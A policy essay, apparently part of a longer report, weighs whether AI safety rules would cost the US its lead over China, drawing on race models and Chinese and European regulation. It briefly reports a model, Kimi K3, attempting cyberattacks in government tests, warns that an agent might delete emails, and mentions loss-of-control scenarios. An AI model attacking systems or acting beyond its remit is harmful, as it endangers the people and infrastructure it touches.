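The American advantage is largest in chips and money. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who say American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms have focused on efficiency. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though these figures exclude Chinese state money. Z.ai, whose GLM models are among China's best, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

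China is ahead on energy infrastructure, and the same Stanford index found that the flow of AI talent to the United States had fallen by 89%. China also has more companies that could produce the next surprise. Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China (*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

It isn't clear how much distillation (training a model on another model's answers) has helped Chinese labs. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on these labs, while Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that it isn't the main reason they keep up.

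Safety rules hardly feature among these causes. A government mainly concerned with keeping its lead in AI would probably start with chips, immigration and power stations. Three days before he signed the order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. That decision could easily help Chinese labs more than any reporting requirement would.

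### China's own rules

China was the first country with binding AI rules, so it is not the unregulated rival that the second premise suggests. Its government issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on synthetic media in 2022, with control of information as a central goal (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" (Zhang et al.).

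Officials have added a lot since then:

- In April 2026 ten government agencies issued rules on ethics review. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that developers of highly autonomous decision-making systems must go through an expert review that the authorities organize.
- In July the government brought in new rules on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, according to Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*. Some large platforms suspended role-play features because of the compliance demands, IAPP reported.
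- Early in the year, regulators restricted OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. They were worried about data security, and a government response team warned that the agent might delete important emails by mistake.

China's legislature included a general AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found no official draft.

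This is evidence against the first premise. Chinese companies narrowed the gap even though they need something close to a license before a public launch, which no American law requires. But catching up is easier than leading, and the Chinese rules mostly concern content, so a developer can train nearly anything it likes. The rules also did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting cyberattacks, which its safeguards allowed throughout the government tests.

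Planning for AI emergencies is more advanced on paper than in practice. Besides the listing in the national emergency plan, a technical committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out what to do before, during and after each. A companion framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Neither document is binding. Seventeen leading companies promised in 2024 to test models before release, but a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results. Western companies have also broken promises. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so.

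China's draft export controls of October 16, 2026 suggest that its government thinks it has technology worth protecting. They cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that exports of 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes designs for stacked AI chips and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve the military. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The ministries took comments until November 15. In China Money Network's *China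 Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the consultant Leonhard Xu points out that companies have to register even exports already under way, though a control usually isn't a ban.

Nobody knows whether China would slow down if the United States did, because the United States hasn't tried it. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence. But Chinese companies may have other ambitions, and the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing on while they voice concerns. China's rules suggest that its leaders will restrict AI when it threatens something they care about, but not that they would do so just to match American restraint.

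### What a few months are worth

A short lead is clearly valuable in hacking because defenders can use the best model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar one. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3. If the next model released this way can do what Mythos did in April 2026, defenders will no longer have time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Even so, having six months of warning instead of seven would be a modest loss.

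A delay would be a much bigger loss during an intelligence explosion. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate, and each month of delay would lose ten months of such progress. So the third premise depends heavily on how fast AI could improve itself, which is unsettled.

If progress stays gradual and Kyle Chan is right about Beijing's aims, the contest is over how widely countries use AI. The objection that early rules cede ground would then apply more strongly to rules on everyday uses, such as software that screens job applicants, than to safety duties for about five frontier developers. Opponents of frontier rules rarely draw this conclusion.

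Good evidence supports the fourth premise, though it concerns older technology. In the 2023 paper "AI-tocracy", Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protest. People fear this kind of harm, but an American lead in frontier models didn't stop the police from using these cameras and software. A lead matters more for military uses and for hacking. China is also not the only possible rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of them could have afforded to compete at today's frontier.

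### Racing to the Precipice

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability, which depends on skill and luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

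The last parameter is enmity, e. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. At e = 1, a team considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its safety to s − Δ. It would want to do so if that beats letting the leader win, that is, if s − Δ > s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that removes the temptation:

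s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and e, which measures how much teams hate losing, is 1. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the risk of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the risk rises to 83%. If there are two teams and they hate losing half as much (e = 0.5), the risk is 42%. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

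The paper doesn't include a government, but adding one is simple. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If a law forces only the leader up to 0.3, the second team can win with a safety level of about 0.1, and the risk rises to about 90%. If the same minimum binds both teams, the second can't go below 0.3, so the leader can choose 0.5 and still win, and the risk falls to 50%. A one-sided minimum of 0.5 would lower the risk to about 70%, because the second team could win at about 0.3, but the leader would still lose. The model therefore supports the race objection to one-sided rules, and it supports shared rules even more strongly.

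Teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other, and later work changes the conclusion by relaxing that and other assumptions.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Going beyond the threshold exposes both firms to disaster. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, the only stable outcome within the main class of strategies they study is for the leader to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, so the firms' expectations matter. Their result on information is also nearly the opposite of Armstrong's, since hidden capabilities make restraint harder in their model. A firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before anyone responds, which supports reporting duties. They think the results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms.

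*To regulate or not* (2019) finds that when a team can win the race soon, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. In a long race, society gains from more risk-taking under some conditions, and regulation would then make things worse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model with a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less painful, and finds that firms would often want to sign. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If governments behave the same way, a long American lead might make Chinese developers less careful.

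The model closest to this dispute is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026). A follower six months behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the learning alone closes about 11% of the gap each month. The follower learns less as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan also finds that some domestic rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, can make the leader's own development safer but raise the risk to the world, because the follower catches up when both are close to the most dangerous systems.

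A pause that binds both countries avoids ceding ground as long as each can catch the other cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could advance faster with each passing month. In Gan's example, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the exact durations.

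*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models three competing labs under one government. In the model, the labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If just one lab slows down, the others respond only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

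### Which policies could cost the lead

The objection has very different force against different policies:

| Policy | How it could slow frontier development | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on training | Stops it for as long as the moratorium lasts | Strong, unless rivals stop too |
| License to train or release | Adds the time an agency takes to decide | Depends on the agency |
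| 45 days of government access before release | Delays sales, but not research inside the company | Weak |
| Reporting duty | Takes some staff time | Very weak |
| Security standards | Takes some money and convenience | May point the other way |
| Unemployment trigger | Does nothing until many people lose their jobs | Very weak before then |
| Draft bill or testing team | Doesn't slow it | None |

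By Gan's numbers, a one-year American moratorium would use up the whole lead, and the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would use up a good part of it. Supporters of a unilateral moratorium therefore need to answer the race objection, either by disputing that the lead matters or by arguing that the danger at home is worse than losing it.

Licensing is the hardest policy to judge, because a well-staffed agency might decide on an application in two weeks and a poorly staffed one in a year. This is one of the better reasons to set up the agency before requiring licenses. Unlike a license to train a model, a license to release one lets the company keep using the model for research while it waits, and may also delay rivals who learn from released models.

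Reporting duties already exist, and California's have applied since January 2026. The companies they cover kept releasing stronger models all year. One year without a control group can't rule out a small effect, but it's hard to see how publishing a safety plan and filing an occasional incident report could delay a company by even a week.

Security standards could lengthen the lead. In Gan's calibration, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and cutting off that learning gives the leader more time. But some of the learning comes from published research and public products, which tighter security wouldn't affect. The 81% figure is implied by the model's other assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

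A law triggered by unemployment has almost nothing to do with frontier AI development. Once in effect, its new taxes might reduce investment, and its limits on replacing workers would slow the use of AI. A country worried about falling behind in everyday use of AI could reasonably object to those limits, but not to longer unemployment benefits.

### Europe's version of the argument

Europeans describe the same worry as one about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. That September, Draghi called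 for a pause in the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which the EU has since postponed.

The concern is real, but it supports a different conclusion from the American argument. Most of the companies that beat European ones are American, so the EU has mainly lost ground to another democracy. Draghi also blamed a fragmented market, scarce venture capital and expensive energy, and repealing the AI Act would fix none of these. One way Europe could come to depend on China is through models that companies download to run on their own servers. In the summer of 2026, the strongest of these were Chinese. A European rule that discouraged Mistral from competing in that market would help its Chinese rivals Moonshot and Z.ai.

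### Setting standards abroad

Supporters of early rules answer that democracies can set the standard for everyone else by legislating first. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that must meet a strict rule to sell in a large market may find it easier to meet the rule everywhere, and other governments copy a law that already exists. The GDPR set such a standard for privacy, and many countries borrowed from it.

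Early AI rules have had mixed influence abroad. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts special duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But Meta refused, and companies can weaken the EU's influence by leaving features out of their European products. Regulating first also does not guarantee that other countries will follow. China regulated before anyone else, and Zhang and colleagues cite research that found its rules had received "comparatively little notice" abroad.

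Frontier safety policies are the most encouraging case. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. California now requires them, New York will from January 2027 in nearly identical words, and the EU's code contains a similar provision. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" that work in much the same way. So the idea has reached China, though no Chinese law requires such policies. Because it began as a company's voluntary policy and later became law, early legislation explains only part of its spread.

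In its Action Plan, the White House argues instead that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. Both theories may be partly true. The EU could set standards without leading in AI because it has 450 million customers, but a country with neither the customers nor the models would probably have little influence, however early it legislated.

### Losing the lead through an accident

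A democracy can also lose ground because it was unprepared. One historical example is the de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that in 1952 became the first jet airliner in service. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and the government grounded the fleet. An improved Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by October 1958, but the Boeing 707 entered transatlantic service the same month. Boeing built about 1,000 707s, while de Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all kinds. The 707 was larger and might have outsold the Comet anyway, but the four-year delay probably hurt the Comet's sales.

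The evidence from AI is recent and thin. The federal restrictions on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 and OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in interrupted leading American companies more than SB 53 has. Better preparation might have shortened or narrowed these interruptions, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. But the June restrictions ended within weeks, and by November the reported gap with China was, if anything, wider. So the United States has not yet measurably lost ground because of the interruptions.

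No one has compared prepared and unprepared countries after similar AI accidents either, because there have been too few. The reply is plausible, and it gets stronger as the possible accident gets worse. If a country lost control of a system and this killed people, its government would probably shut down far more than one company's training run, and it would decide within days what to shut down. If its officials could tell which models were dangerous, they could leave the others running.
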